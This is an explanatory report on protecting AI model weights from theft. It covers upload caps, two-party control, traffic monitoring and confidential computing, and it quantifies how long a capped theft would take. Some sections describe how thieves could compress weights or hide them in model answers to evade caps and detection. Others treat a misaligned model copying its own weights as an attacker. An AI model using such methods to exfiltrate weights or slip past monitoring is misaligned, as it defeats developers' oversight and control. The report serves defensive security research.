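# Limits on outbound data and controls on access as defences against the theft of AI model weights

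## What is protected, from whom, and by which controls

The weights of an AI model are the billions or trillions of numbers set during training. Anyone who has them and suitable computers can run the model. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google keep the weights of their strongest models private and sell only access to the models. A thief who copied the weights could run the model without the filters, logs and account checks that the developer puts around it. Security engineers use the word exfiltration for copying data out of its owner's systems without permission.

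Most of what protects weights is ordinary computer security. Four controls come up repeatedly in plans for protecting weights in particular:

- An upload cap limits how much data may leave a network or data centre in a given time.
- Two-party control is a rule that nobody can reach the weights without a second person's approval.
- Monitoring of model traffic means logging and inspecting the network connections that an AI model opens through its tools, and cutting those that look wrong.
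- Confidential computing means running software in a part of a chip that hides its data from the machine's owner and operating system.

### The file and its size

RAND, the American research organisation, explained in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) why it concentrated on weights rather than developers' other secrets. Training a frontier model takes data, know-how and a great deal of computing; the report cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both models from 2023. A thief with the weights avoids all of that but still needs hardware to run the model and its architecture, the layout of the calculation that uses the weights. The structure of the weights may reveal the architecture. Nobody can memorise the weights, and most people who work with a model never need to read the whole file, whereas guarding the architecture is close to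 hopeless because many employees need to know it and an engineer can memorise it.

The size of that file in bytes is the number of weights (also called parameters) multiplied by the bits used for each, divided by eight. Developers of closed models publish neither figure, so the best public guide is open-weight models, which anyone may download. Some of the largest come from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. Its Kimi K2, released in July 2025, had 1 trillion parameters. The blog post *moonshotai/Kimi-K2-Instruct* (Willison, 2025) gives the size of its files as 958.52 GB, or about one byte per parameter. Kimi K3 followed in July 2026 with 2.8 trillion parameters, and *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (Willison, 2026) gives the size of its files as 1.56 TB.

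The model's parameter count nearly tripled in a year, but the file grew by only 63%. This is because the weights use a 4-bit format, according to the developer's own description, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*. At exactly 4 bits each, 2.8 trillion parameters would take 1.4 TB. The format also stores scaling factors, and some parts of the model probably keep more bits, which would account for the rest of the file. The weights of its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, came out in November 2026. *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, a report on the Chinese technology site IT之家, gives their size as about 5.6 TB at 16 bits and about 1.4 TB at 4 bits.

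A large current model therefore takes up roughly half a terabyte to several terabytes, depending as much on the number format as on the number of parameters. This is a problem for any defence that relies on the weights being large. RAND assumed in 2024 that frontier models would keep growing, and that their size would make unauthorised copying easier to notice or prevent. Kimi's parameter count did grow, but storing the parameters at lower precision removed much of that advantage.

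### Where the copies sit

A commercial model's weights exist as multiple copies in different places. RAND distinguishes five settings in which a developer has to protect them: training, research on the trained model, use inside the company, the public service, and installations where another organisation runs the model on its own premises. The public service alone can need many inference servers, which hold the weights and produce the model's answers, and many of these servers may be in a cloud company's data centres. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), co-lead of an industry group working on protection against states, said that weights were sometimes still on researchers' laptops, though she expected developers to move them back into data centres.

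Attackers can also steal weights from copies that developers have overlooked. RAND mentions backups, intermediate versions left over from training, and temporary copies that a researcher forgot to delete. Its examples come from other industries. Attackers got Uber's user data through backups in a less protected part of its systems. In 2023 Microsoft accidentally exposed 38 TB of internal data, equivalent to 24 copies of Kimi K3, through a token that granted more access than intended. An attacker who steals a forgotten copy from outside the guarded zone avoids every control on that zone, so RAND wants developers to gather all copies in a small number of monitored systems at a fairly early step on its five-level scale of protection.

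### Why a theft cannot be undone

A developer can see what people ask a model it serves, and if it finds a fault it can retrain the model, add a filter, close an abusive customer's account or switch the service off. It can do none of this with a copy on someone else's computers. The new holder can make further copies and train away the model's refusals. Thiergart considered the loss of safety training, and of control over who uses the model and for what, far more harmful than the loss of intellectual property. If the holder publishes the file, guarding the remaining copies no longer serves a purpose. RAND reported in 2024 that this kind of irreversible leak had already happened to one, and arguably two, of the most capable models of their time.

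A stolen model becomes outdated when its developer releases a newer one, but the thief can also train it further. Moonshot released K3.1 Pro about three months after K3, and made it by training K3 further. The French developer Mistral gave its trillion-parameter Large 4 three weeks of extra training before releasing the weights. Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, reported that this raised its scores in coding and cyber defence. Both companies had the staff and computing power of a serious AI developer. A criminal gang is less likely to have these than a government, so it would get less from the same stolen weights.

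### A theft in four stages

Suppose an outside group wants the weights of a model that a developer serves to the public from a rented data centre.

RAND lists 38 kinds of attack that can help a thief reach the weights, and many exploit ordinary weaknesses such as an unpatched program, a reused password or a careless supplier. In the breach of the password manager LastPass, the attackers got into an employee's personal computer through a flaw in its media software that the maker had fixed more than two years earlier. They then recorded the employee's keystrokes to get a password to sensitive company material.

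In the second stage, the intruders move through the network. The first machine they control will seldom have access to the weights, so they collect passwords and permissions until they control an account or machine that does. RAND's interviewees worried about emergency accounts, which some administrators and legal staff hold so that they can access everything in an emergency.

Third, the group has to reach the weights in readable form. Encrypted files on a disk are useless without the key. Methods in ordinary use cannot run a model on encrypted weights, so each inference server decrypts them and holds them in memory while it works. The group therefore needs either the key or control of a server that holds the decrypted weights.

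Finally, the attackers must get the data out, either over the network or on a storage device that somebody carries out of the building. This is the only stage at which the size of the file makes the theft harder.

None of the four controls acts on the first stage, because all are designed on the assumption that someone hostile will get in or is already inside. Two-party control acts mainly on the third stage. It means that one employee's account is no longer enough to access the weights, whether the employee misuses it or an outsider has stolen it. Exceptions weaken this protection, and RAND notes that systems requiring several approvals commonly have a bypass for urgent cases.

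Confidential computing also acts on the third stage, by removing the readable copy of the weights from the server's memory. The processor keeps the weights encrypted everywhere except in its own protected area. The developer's key system requires attestation, a statement signed by the chip that identifies the software it is running, before releasing the decryption key. An administrator of the machine, or an intruder with an administrator's powers, should then be unable to read the weights.

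The upload cap acts on the fourth stage and works the same way whoever the thief is and however they got there. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for protection against the most capable states, calls for a physical limit on bandwidth around the zone that holds the weights, so that it stops exfiltration "even if other security measures fail". The cap does not cover storage devices. Under the draft, transfers too large for the cap travel on encrypted physical media, so carrying weights out of the building becomes a normal procedure that also has to be guarded.

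Monitoring of model traffic covers the second and fourth stages when an AI model moves the data. Unlike the other controls, it only detects a theft, so a person or an automatic rule has to cut the connection before too much data has left.

RAND also lists the route of training an imitation on the model's answers. Neither two-party control nor confidential computing prevents this, because the imitator never accesses the weights.

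### Three attackers

An insider is someone with legitimate access to the systems or premises of the developer or its suppliers. Insiders have already completed the first stage, and often the second. They know which copies exist and which rules people ignore. But they have a reputation and a job to lose, and they usually act alone, so requiring a second person's approval hinders them more than other attackers. The experts RAND consulted generally agreed that insiders were a significant source of risk, though they disagreed about much else. Insiders may also act on behalf of someone else, as RAND's list of attacks includes bribery, extortion and placing a candidate in a job.

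A state attacker is a government's intelligence or military hacking service, or a group working for one. Thiergart and colleagues describe an adversary equivalent to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of what is publicly known, who can work for years and spend up to $1 billion on one operation. Such a service keeps a stock of software flaws that the software's makers do not know about. It has usually paid for these long before it picks a target, so RAND warns against judging a system's safety by what it would cost to break into it from scratch. The service can also tamper with equipment on its way to the customer, enter buildings, and pick up the signals that electronic devices give off. Patience may be its most useful asset against an upload cap, because the cap slows the theft but someone still has to detect it. RAND writes that most intrusions by the most advanced groups go undiscovered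 for years.

The third attacker is the model itself. It is fast, may be able to run many copies at once, and has whatever tools its developer has given it, such as a command line, a browser, and permission to write and run programs. In her 2025 talk, Thiergart called for treating AI models as a new type of insider. The draft standard does so for models that are misaligned, meaning that they pursue aims their developers did not intend, and for models that an outsider has compromised. It contains no measures specific to misaligned models, on the grounds that the defences needed against them overlap substantially with defences against states. That is plausible for an upload cap. It is less plausible for two-party control, which assumes that the second person can understand what they are approving, because this is harder when a model works much faster than its supervisors.

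### Why a model does not have its own weights

Self-exfiltration is the copying of a model's weights by the model itself. Although a model consists of its weights, running it does not give it access to them. A program on the inference server takes in text, runs it through the calculation that the weights define, and returns more text. Nothing in this process lets the model read the server's memory, much as a person cannot list the strengths of the connections in their own brain. When a model uses tools, the commands it writes usually run on a separate, isolated computer that does not hold the weights.

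A model that tried to copy itself would therefore face the same task as a human intruder. From the machine where its commands run, it would have to reach a system that stores or uses the weights, get them in readable form and send them out. It would also need data-centre hardware to run the copy, since IT之家 points out that a single consumer machine practically cannot run a model like Kimi K3.1 Pro, even quantised to 4 bits. A state already has such hardware, but an escaped model would have to rent it or break into it.

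How close a model comes to having access to weights depends on the work its developer gives it. A customer-service assistant with no tools is far from having such access. A model that maintains the training software or runs experiments on other models may have permissions that give it direct access, and AI systems now do much of that work at the leading companies. Thiergart and colleagues therefore place training and inference in isolated zones that they call weight enclaves, where only approved and signed code may run. They place experiments carried out by AI models in confined environments outside the enclaves.

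Some of the evidence on how well the four controls work comes from calculations, which show how long a cap would delay a theft if their assumptions hold. Experiments and laboratory attacks show what is technically possible under the conditions tested. Expert assessments show what specialists believe, and company documents show what developers say they have built. Recorded incidents, from leaked weights to models that reached outside networks, show what has gone wrong, but only in the cases that came to light.

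## Calculations of how long an upload cap delays a theft

Ryan Greenblatt set out the case for an upload cap in February 2024, in *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, published by the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research. A page of text takes about 3 KB, while a frontier model's weights take terabytes, so a developer could set a cap that lets every answer out of a data centre but makes stealing the weights slow. The cap would still slow the theft if attackers controlled every inference server. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026), a paper on compressing answers, points out that if only 10 GB leaves a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 GB from it, whatever they hacked.

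In the strong version of the proposal, a model sends out less data over its whole life than its weights contain, so nobody can steal them over the network. In the weak version, the model sends out more than that, but a thief would still need a conspicuous share of the traffic for a long time. Greenblatt gave about 25% odds that a cap could fairly cheaply rule out any theft that did not get past the building's physical security, and about 60% odds that compressing answers and restricting uploads would be a useful line of defence even without strong guarantees. These are guesses by Greenblatt, who disclaimed security expertise and had spent about four hours on the post and 30 to 50 hours thinking about the idea and discussing it.

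The post also sketches a data centre built around a meter. It has thick concrete walls, a Faraday cage (a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals) and a single entrance for people, power and cables. Guards search and scan everyone who leaves, and maintenance staff work in groups of five and watch each other. Splitters on the fibre-optic cable feed several separate meters, and the cable can carry so little that sending the weights would take a long time even if every meter failed.

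Thieves could still steal the weights physically, for example by drilling through a wall or smuggling out a storage device. A pocket-sized drive holds 2 TB, which is more than all of Kimi K3. Greenblatt still thought that forcing thieves to attempt physical theft would be a big win, and against a remote attacker it probably would be. A cap also does little to prevent hackers from running the model on the developer's own machines.

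An upload cap also does not protect insights about how to train models, which RAND notes can leak through conversations or a visible screen. Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, compared 1 KB a month for stealing such secrets with 2 TB a month for stealing weights. The second figure is two billion times the first, not about a million times as Dean states.

### The time formula

Under the weak version, the question is how many days the theft takes:

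days = (size of weights × compression ratio) / (daily cap × share of the cap the thief can use)

The compression ratio is the compressed size divided by the original size, so a ratio of 0.1 means that the thief has shrunk the file to a tenth of its size. If the weights are 2 TB and the cap is 1 TB a day, a thief who used the whole cap and no compression would need 2 days, but no customer would get an answer during that time and the developer would notice quickly. A thief who used 5% of the cap would send 50 GB a day and need 40 days. A compression ratio of 0.1 would reduce that to 4 days.

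Large services run from many data centres, which can change how long a theft takes. Suppose the same 1 TB of daily traffic is split evenly between ten sites, each with a full copy of the weights. Each site then needs a cap of only 0.1 TB a day, so a thief inside one site needs ten times as long, but a thief inside all ten can take a different tenth of the file from each and finish in the original time. If the developer splits the traffic but leaves every site's cap at 1 TB a day, the thief inside all ten needs only a tenth of the original time.

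| Where the thief is | Cap at each site | Days at full use | Days at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The only site | 1 TB a day | 2 | 40 |
| One site of ten | 0.1 TB a day | 20 | 400 |
| All ten sites | 0.1 TB a day | 2 | 40 |
| All ten sites | 1 TB a day | 0.2 | 4 |

Breaking into ten sites probably takes much less than ten times the work of breaking into one, since the sites are likely to run the same software and have the same administrators. Splitting the traffic therefore helps most against someone who has access to only one building, such as a technician.

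### What share of the cap a thief can use

The share is the least certain number in the formula, and it depends partly on the developer. Customer traffic varies by the hour, so a cap has to sit above average traffic or the service will fail at busy times. A thief can use the spare capacity without any customer missing an answer. If average traffic is 1 TB a day and the cap is 2 TB, the thief can send out 1 TB a day and finish copying a 2 TB file in two days. If average traffic is 0.95 TB a day and the cap is 1 TB, copying the same file takes 40 days.

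Developers can reduce the problem with a limiter that lets traffic briefly exceed its average but caps the daily total. The cap then needs extra room only for busy days, not for busy hours. Staff could also compare the bytes that left with the answers that customers received, though this is harder if the thief controls the servers that keep the count. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) adds that the load on inference servers varies so much that normal swings could hide an attacker's activity.

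If the developer inspects outbound data and blocks anything that does not look like an answer, the thief has to hide pieces of the weights inside answers, a technique called steganography. Greenblatt expected this to keep the share of outbound data the thief could use small. Faking a huge number of requests for months is hard even for someone who has hacked the data centre, and altering answers to real customers risks making those answers visibly worse.

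In Brown and colleagues' formula for such a theft, the denominator is the data each user receives per day, multiplied by the number of accounts the thief controls and by the fraction of each answer that can carry hidden data. They assumed that the service has 100 million daily users, that the thief can control at most 200,000 accounts without them standing out, and that at most a tenth of each answer can carry hidden data. The thief's share is then at most 0.02% of all traffic, which is 1/250 of the 5% in the example above. If every user receives ten pages of text a day, the service sends out 3 TB a day and the thief gets at most 0.6 GB of it.

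The answer also depends heavily on what the service produces. Brown and colleagues took a model of 1.8 trillion parameters at 16 bits each, or 3.6 TB, and considered a compression ratio of 1/32, which they call extreme. Their assumptions give these times:

| What an average user receives in a day | Full 3.6 TB file | File compressed to 1/32 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 pages of text | 6,000 days | 188 days |
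| The same and one image | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| The same and 30 minutes of speech | 5.9 days | 4.5 hours |
| The same and 30 minutes of video | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes |

A single image a day multiplies the traffic by about 50, and half an hour of video makes the cap almost useless. The paper suggests keeping the language model on servers that send out only text and using other machines to turn that text into speech or pictures, so that the tight cap applies only to the text servers. This does not help if the model that needs protecting produces the images or speech itself.

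### Staff, logs and agents inside the company

Employees, as well as customers, need data from the servers. They run automated tests with many queries and want to analyse the results on their own machines, and they download logs. A complete log can be much larger than the answers, because it includes what users sent and what the model wrote while reasoning. If answers are a tenth of all the text, a site that sends out 1 TB of answers a day produces 10 TB of logs, and exporting the logs as well would raise the required cap from 1 TB to 11 TB a day.

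Greenblatt's solution was to have approved researchers work on computers in a neighbouring data centre, with one upload limit between the weights and those computers and another between the computers and the outside world. A thief could still copy the weights to the researchers' computers, but the developer controls those.

AI agents that work for the developer can use the same arrangement, and may need it more than people do. In spring 2026 one OpenAI employee used 603 billion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) in 30 days. If a tenth of those were output, at 2 bytes each, the output came to about 120 GB, or 4 GB a day. Hardly any of this has to leave the building if the agents' code and tools are inside too. The agents' reasoning and rejected drafts can also stay inside. But an agent that works on outside websites or in customers' systems needs an outside connection,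 and its traffic is less predictable than a chat answer, so the cap needs to leave more room for it.

### Lifetime output against the size of the file

Whether the strong version can work depends on how much a model sends out before its developer retires it. Greenblatt expected this total to be roughly the size of the weights, at least for a developer's best model, reasoning that a company that spent far more on running a model than on training it would do better to train a better one. So a top model should process at most 10 to 100 times as many tokens in use as in training, and perhaps far fewer. Under the Chinchilla scaling laws, a 2022 finding on how to get the most capable model from a given training budget, a developer trains on about 20 tokens per parameter.

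By the usual rule of thumb, training a model on a token takes about three times as much computing as processing one when the model is running. If a company trains a model on 20 tokens per parameter and uses as much computing to run it as to train it, the model can therefore process about 60 tokens per parameter while running. Most of these tokens are text that users send in, which doesn't have to leave the data centre. If a tenth are answers, the model sends out 6 tokens per parameter.

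At 2 bytes a token, six tokens per parameter come to 12 bytes of answers, while the parameter itself takes up half a byte to one byte. The answers would be 12 to 24 times the size of the weights file, so the strong version fails unless the developer compresses them. Greenblatt's optimistic estimate was that using a weaker model to compress the answers might bring them down to 0.1 bits per token. Six tokens would then take 0.6 bits, against 4 to 8 bits for the parameter, and the strong version would work. Compression also helps the weak version, because the developer can lower the cap as traffic falls.

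Greenblatt imagined a future GPT-6 writing a short book for everyone on earth. Eight billion books of 100,000 tokens come to 8 × 10^14 tokens, which at 0.1 bits per token is about 10^13 bytes, or 10 TB. Greenblatt assumed that GPT-4's weights compressed to 1 TB and that each new generation would have ten times as many parameters, so GPT-6's compressed weights would take up 10^14 bytes, or 100 TB, about ten times as much as the books.

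No open-weight model is close to 100 TB. The 8 billion short books in the thought experiment would be more than six times the size of Kimi K3. The quantity of text, however, is now realistic. *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google's model APIs, the interfaces through which other companies' software uses its models, handled nearly 32 billion tokens a minute in October 2026, or about 46 trillion a day. If a tenth of those are output, Google's customers receive that much text in under six months, though from several models rather than one.

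Greenblatt later judged the strategy somewhat less compelling because developers had turned towards smaller models that do more reasoning for each answer. He guessed from the speed of OpenAI's o1-mini, with very low confidence, that it had about 100 billion parameters. At one byte per parameter, the model would take up 0.1 TB, and a thief using 5% of a 1 TB daily cap could upload it in two days. The extra reasoning partly makes up for this, since users do not normally need to see it and it can stay in the data centre. Models with trillions of parameters also still exist, such as those in the Kimi series. The budget argument probably still holds best for a developer's largest model and worst for the cheap ones that serve most requests, as Greenblatt acknowledged in the post.

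### Traffic in 2025 and 2026

Later estimates start from daily traffic instead of lifetime totals. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) assumes a 1 TB model and 1,000 GB of outbound traffic a day, so a thief using all of that traffic would need about one day. The traffic figure is the right order of magnitude for OpenAI at that time. Its API was processing 6 billion tokens a minute in October 2025, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Bests Google in Race for Consumer AI Token Consumption*. If a tenth of those tokens were output, at 2 bytes each, the API's output was 1.7 TB a day, excluding ChatGPT.

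In early 2026 a commenter on the proposal gave higher figures for both numbers, at 1 to 10 TB of output per data centre per day and 1 to 10 TB for the weights. Across these ranges, a thief who used all of the daily output would need between 2.4 hours and 10 days, and one who used 5% of it would need between 2 and 200 days. These ranges are too wide to give much indication of the delay at any actual data centre.

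The upper end for traffic was probably too high at the time. Google's monthly total had doubled between May and July 2025, to about 1 quadrillion tokens, and the commenter assumed that it would keep doubling every two months. By May 2026 it had reached 3.2 quadrillion, about a tenth of what that pace would have produced. If a tenth of those tokens are again taken to be output, and the traffic is spread over ten data centres (the commenter's guess), each site sends out about 2 TB per day.

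The October figure for Google's APIs is equivalent to about 9 TB of output a day across all sites. Rijo reports that token traffic had grown by 40% in three months, and it had doubled since April. Weight files are growing more slowly, if Kimi's 63% growth in a year is a guide. If traffic keeps doubling every six months while files grow at that rate, the delay from a cap that just fits the traffic will shrink by about 60% each year. New data centres would offset some of this by spreading the traffic over more sites, and better compression of answers could offset more.

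All these figures rest on guesses about how large the models are, how much of the traffic is output, and how many sites hold a copy. Developers know the actual values and could use them instead. Greenblatt wrote in 2024 that whether the proposal was viable depended substantially on information that only the companies had.

### Three speeds of theft

Rinberg and colleagues sort thefts by speed. A fast theft is over before anyone can intervene, for example because 10,000 servers each leak a ten-thousandth of the file. An intermediate theft takes days or weeks, which gives a security team the chance to find it and cut the connection. A slow theft takes months or years, and by then the model may no longer be worth having.

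*AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025, describes a theft that takes under two hours. Its fictional data centre can send out around 100 GB a second. About 25 servers each leak roughly 100 GB of a 3 TB model, and each piece takes a couple of minutes. Alarms are of little use at that speed. A cap of 1 TB a day averages 12 MB a second, less than 1/8,000 of what that data centre can send. Under this cap, stealing the same model would take at least three days, or 60 days if the thief could use only 5% of the allowance.

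Those 60 days happen to match the time limit in a standard that Dean proposed in a supplement to the scenario. Dean rates the security of weights by whether a developer has a 95% chance of preventing a given class of attacker from stealing them in under two months. Dean thought the main challenge in reaching the level that stops criminal syndicates and insiders was restricting high-bandwidth connections out of data centres.

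A cap only gives defenders more time to detect a theft. Brown and colleagues model detection as a fixed chance p each day, so a theft lasting T days succeeds with probability (1 − p)^T. They assumed a p of 0.1%, reasoning that attackers would adjust their activity to keep it low. A 40-day theft then succeeds 96% of the time. With a p of 1% it succeeds 67% of the time, and with 10% only 1.5%. Making the cap ten times tighter stretches the theft to 400 days, which also lowers the success rate to 67% at the original p of 0.1%. Over this range, improving detection tenfold has about the same effect as cutting the cap to a tenth, and it does not slow the service for customers.

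The paper acknowledges that the fixed daily chance of detection is a simplification, because a thief who takes more per day should be easier to spot. *A Simple Data Exfiltration Game* (2025), which models data theft in general, lets the attacker spread the theft of a fixed amount of data over a longer time, making the transfers in each period smaller. The defender chooses how large a transfer must be to trigger an inspection. A low threshold stops almost all theft, but the inspections can cost more than they save, so the cheapest policy lets some small transfers through. A patient thief may therefore be able to steal weights in transfers too small to be inspected. Whether such a slow theft is worthwhile depends on the upload cap and the size of the file.

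The developer also has to act on an alarm before the last piece leaves. Brown and colleagues assume that part of a model is worth far less than all of it, so cutting the connection on day 39 of 40 would count as a success. That requires someone with the authority to take a commercial service offline on a suspicion. The developer also has to find the intruder before reconnecting, since a thief who keeps both the access and the pieces already taken can continue the theft. Replacing the model with a newer one helps because old pieces do not fit the new weights, but only if no copy of the old version stays online. State groups are the hardest to stop this way. They often stay hidden for years, and if they do, p is close to zero and even a 400-day theft is likely to succeed.

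## Experiments on compressing weights and compressing answers

When a developer caps uploads, a thief can steal the weights sooner by compressing them, and the developer can slow the theft by compressing the model's answers and lowering the cap. In the first months of 2026, Brown and colleagues published experiments on compressing weights, and *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* reported experiments on compressing answers.

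### Stealing a damaged copy

Companies compress weights to make models cheaper to run. They often go down to 4 bits per weight but seldom much lower, because the compressed model has to answer well and quickly without further repair. A thief could compress the weights further, because a damaged copy can be repaired later, even if the repair is slow.

Brown and colleagues replaced small groups of weights with the closest matches from a list of patterns, stored only each pattern's number in the list, and then trained the rebuilt model further to undo the damage. They tested this on two small open-weight models from Alibaba, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. The table gives the models' scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores about 25. It includes AQLM, a leading compression method for models that have to run efficiently, for comparison.

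| Model | Bits per weight | Compressed, then repaired | AQLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 16 (original) | 56.5 | 56.5 |
| | 2.03 | 55.5 | 50.7 |
| | 1.15 | 54.9 | 23.5 |
| | 0.58 | 48.4 | 24.1 |
| Qwen2-7B | 16 (original) | 70.5 | 70.5 |
| | 3.01 | 65.5 | 65.6 |
| | 2.26 | 61.2 | 60.3 |
| | 1.5 | 48.5 | 34.0 |

The smaller model lost only 1.6 points on MMLU at 1.15 bits per weight, whereas AQLM reduced its score to chance level. Going from 16 bits to 1.15 is about a 14-fold reduction, though the paper reports it as 16-fold. The knowledge came from the compressed weights, since the same repair training applied to random weights produced a score of 25.6. But MMLU understates the damage from compression. The model's average error in predicting ordinary web text rose from 3.28 to 3.69, which means that it typically gave the correct next token about a third less probability than before.

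The 7-billion-parameter model did much worse than the 1.5-billion-parameter model. At 1.5 bits per weight, its file would be about 1.3 GB, and it scored 48.5. The smaller model scored 55.5 from a file of about 0.4 GB, so a thief would have done better to steal that one. The larger model may have scored lower because its repair used only 50 million tokens of further training, compared with 1 billion for the smaller model. These results can't show whether the larger model compresses worse or just needed more repair.

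They also leave open how much training it would take to repair a frontier model. One billion tokens is only about 0.014% of the 7 trillion used to train Qwen2 originally, but it is two-thirds of a token per weight. At that rate, repairing a model with 1.8 trillion weights would take 1.2 trillion tokens. A state could probably manage that, but a criminal group would struggle.

The paper's most alarming figure is that Meta's Llama-3-70B may compress 160-fold, to 0.1 bits per weight, so that all 70 billion weights would fit in less than 1 GB. That figure is based only on how close the rebuilt weights were, on average, to the originals. Brown and colleagues did not test what the rebuilt model could do, citing a lack of resources.

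Average error is a poor guide to a model's ability. Mei, Kim and colleagues (2026) point out in *ShamAN-Q* that accuracy also depends on which parts of a layer's input and output absorb the error. In *All for 1-Bit*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested the abilities of Llama-3-70B. The original model averaged 79.1 on their tests, and the best of the older compression methods they compared averaged 60.8 at 2.5 bits per weight. Their own method outperformed the older ones at 1 bit, but that is still ten times the size that the 160-fold figure assumes. None of these methods includes the long repair a thief could add, so the results don't rule out the 160-fold figure, but it remains a guess.

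There is better evidence for compression to about half a bit per weight. Mei and colleagues compressed an 8-billion-parameter model without long retraining. Its average score on reasoning tests fell steadily, without collapsing, from 49.7% at about 1 bit per weight to 44.7% at 0.8 bits and 41.0% at 0.55 bits.

Brown and colleagues suggest that larger models may be easier to compress, because the error in the weights fell with size in Pythia, a family of open research models. *Scaling Law for Quantization-Aware Training* (2025), based on 268 training experiments at 4-bit precision, reports that the error falls as models grow but rises with the amount of training data. Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, likewise found that compressing a finished model does more harm the more data it was trained on. Frontier models are very large and are trained on a great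 deal of data, so the two effects work in opposite directions.

### What compression does to the odds of a theft

Brown and colleagues estimate that smuggling out a large model's full 16-bit file in text answers to fake accounts would take 6,000 days. Compressing the file to 1/32 of its size, or half a bit per weight, would cut that to about 188 days.

The next table applies the same calculation to two more file sizes: 4 bits per weight, as in Kimi K3, and 1.15 bits per weight, at which the small model still did well. The chances of success are based on the paper's 0.1% daily chance of detection.

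| Bits per weight | Days, text only | Chance of success | Days, text and one image | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 6,000 | 0.2% | 118 | 89% |
| 4 | 1,500 | 22% | 29 | 97% |
| 1.15 | 431 | 65% | 8.5 | 99% |
| 0.5 | 188 | 83% | 3.7 | over 99% |

When the servers send only text, the theft is very unlikely to succeed without compression but likely to succeed with it. When each user also gets one image a day, the thief will probably succeed even without compression. Much of the gain at the top of the table depends on the format in which the developer stores the weights. Compressing to 1.15 bits shrinks 16-bit weights about 14-fold, but weights already stored at 4 bits only about 3.5-fold.

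Better detection would undo most of this gain. If the daily chance of detection rose to 1%, the 188-day theft would succeed 15% of the time instead of 83%.

The paper lists two limitations besides the fixed chance of detection. Its model of theft uses single estimates or simple ranges for its inputs, without assigning probabilities to the values. It also leaves out the computing work of compression, which the thief has to do on the developer's servers before sending anything. That work might expose the thief, although a careful thief could compress the file in small pieces. Mei and colleagues needed four and a half hours on one data-centre chip to compress 4 billion parameters. At the same rate, a trillion parameters would take more than 1,000 chip-hours, though their method differs from the one in the theft study and the time may not grow in proportion.

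### Changing the weights to protect them

Brown and colleagues also tried three defences that alter the weights. One makes them harder to compress. Compression relies on patterns that repeat across a layer, so they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens with a penalty whenever rows of weights resembled each other. This made the model 3 to 10% harder to compress. At best, that would lengthen a 188-day theft to about 206 days, and a developer could get the same delay by lowering the cap by about 9%.

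Another defence, which Buck Shlegeris proposed in 2023, keeps changing the weights so that pieces stolen at different times don't fit together. This is possible because different weights can produce the same model. A server can transform one set of weights in a layer and apply the opposite transformation to another set without changing the layer's output, just as doubling 6 and halving 4 still gives a product of 24. A thief can defeat the defence by using the product of the two sets, which never changes, to convert all the pieces to a common form.

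The researchers tested part of this counterattack. They converted one layer of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, inserted it into a smaller model and recovered its usefulness within tens of training steps. Recovering every layer at once was much harder, so the defence may still create some work for a thief. Adding noise to the weights made the conversion nearly 50% less accurate but reduced performance on MMLU by 6%, and the researchers concede that a capable attacker could filter out noise this simple.

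The third defence is a forensic watermark, a hidden mark that lets the owner trace a stolen copy but does not slow the theft. Brown and colleagues spread a 128-bit message, which can record when and where a copy was made, across randomly chosen weights in one layer. Marking the layer took a tenth of a second. They could still read the whole message after further training on 1.2 million tokens.

They consider the watermark the most attractive of the three defences because it requires few resources and survived that training. But the test was mild. Repairing the compressed 1.5-billion-parameter model took 1 billion tokens, more than 800 times as many as the test used, and the compression that precedes the repair changes nearly every weight. The researchers report no test of the watermark against their own compression attack and say they did not test deliberate removal. The weaknesses of earlier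 watermarks give reason for doubt. *Watermarks for Embeddings-as-a-Service Large Language Models* (2025) reviews attacks that removed such marks by deleting redundant weights or disabled them by rearranging the model's structure. *Invariant-based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models* (2025), which proposes a sturdier design, lists further training and lower precision among the changes that earlier marks struggled to withstand.

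The owner also needs the stolen weights to read the mark. The owner may obtain them if a thief publishes them or the police seize a server. If a state runs the model in secret on its own computers, the owner cannot examine the weights.

### Sending answers in fewer bits

Text is easier to compress than weights because a language model can predict much of it. Arithmetic coding uses those predictions to turn a text into a single number between 0 and 1.

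Suppose an answer is two tokens long. The model gives the first token a probability of 1/2, so the coder keeps half of the range, say from 0 to 0.5. It gives the second token a probability of 1/4, so the coder keeps a quarter of that half, from 0 to 0.125. Any number in this final range identifies both tokens, and picking out an eighth of the original range takes 3 bits. The receiver runs the same model to get the same probabilities and uses them to recover the tokens from the number.

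A token with probability p takes log2(1/p) bits to encode. Without predictions, a token from a vocabulary of 32,000 takes about 15 bits, so the coder has shrunk this two-token answer from 30 bits to 3, a compression ratio of 0.1.

The model that makes the predictions can differ from the one that wrote the answer. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* used Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model that a developer could safely run on both sides of the cap. On real chatbot conversations, it achieved a compression ratio of 0.18. The common compression program gzip achieved 0.44 by the measure in the paper's appendix.

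They then trained adapters, small add-ons that specialise a model, for ten topics such as programming and role-play. With the right adapter, the ratio fell to 0.09. A program that chose the adapter from the user's prompt alone picked the right topic only 55% of the time, but the ratio was still 0.10, or about 1.4 bits per token. Wrong adapters also helped, because chatbot answers on different topics have a lot in common. On Wikipedia articles, adapters improved the ratio only from 0.176 to 0.148, so the gain depends on what the model is writing.

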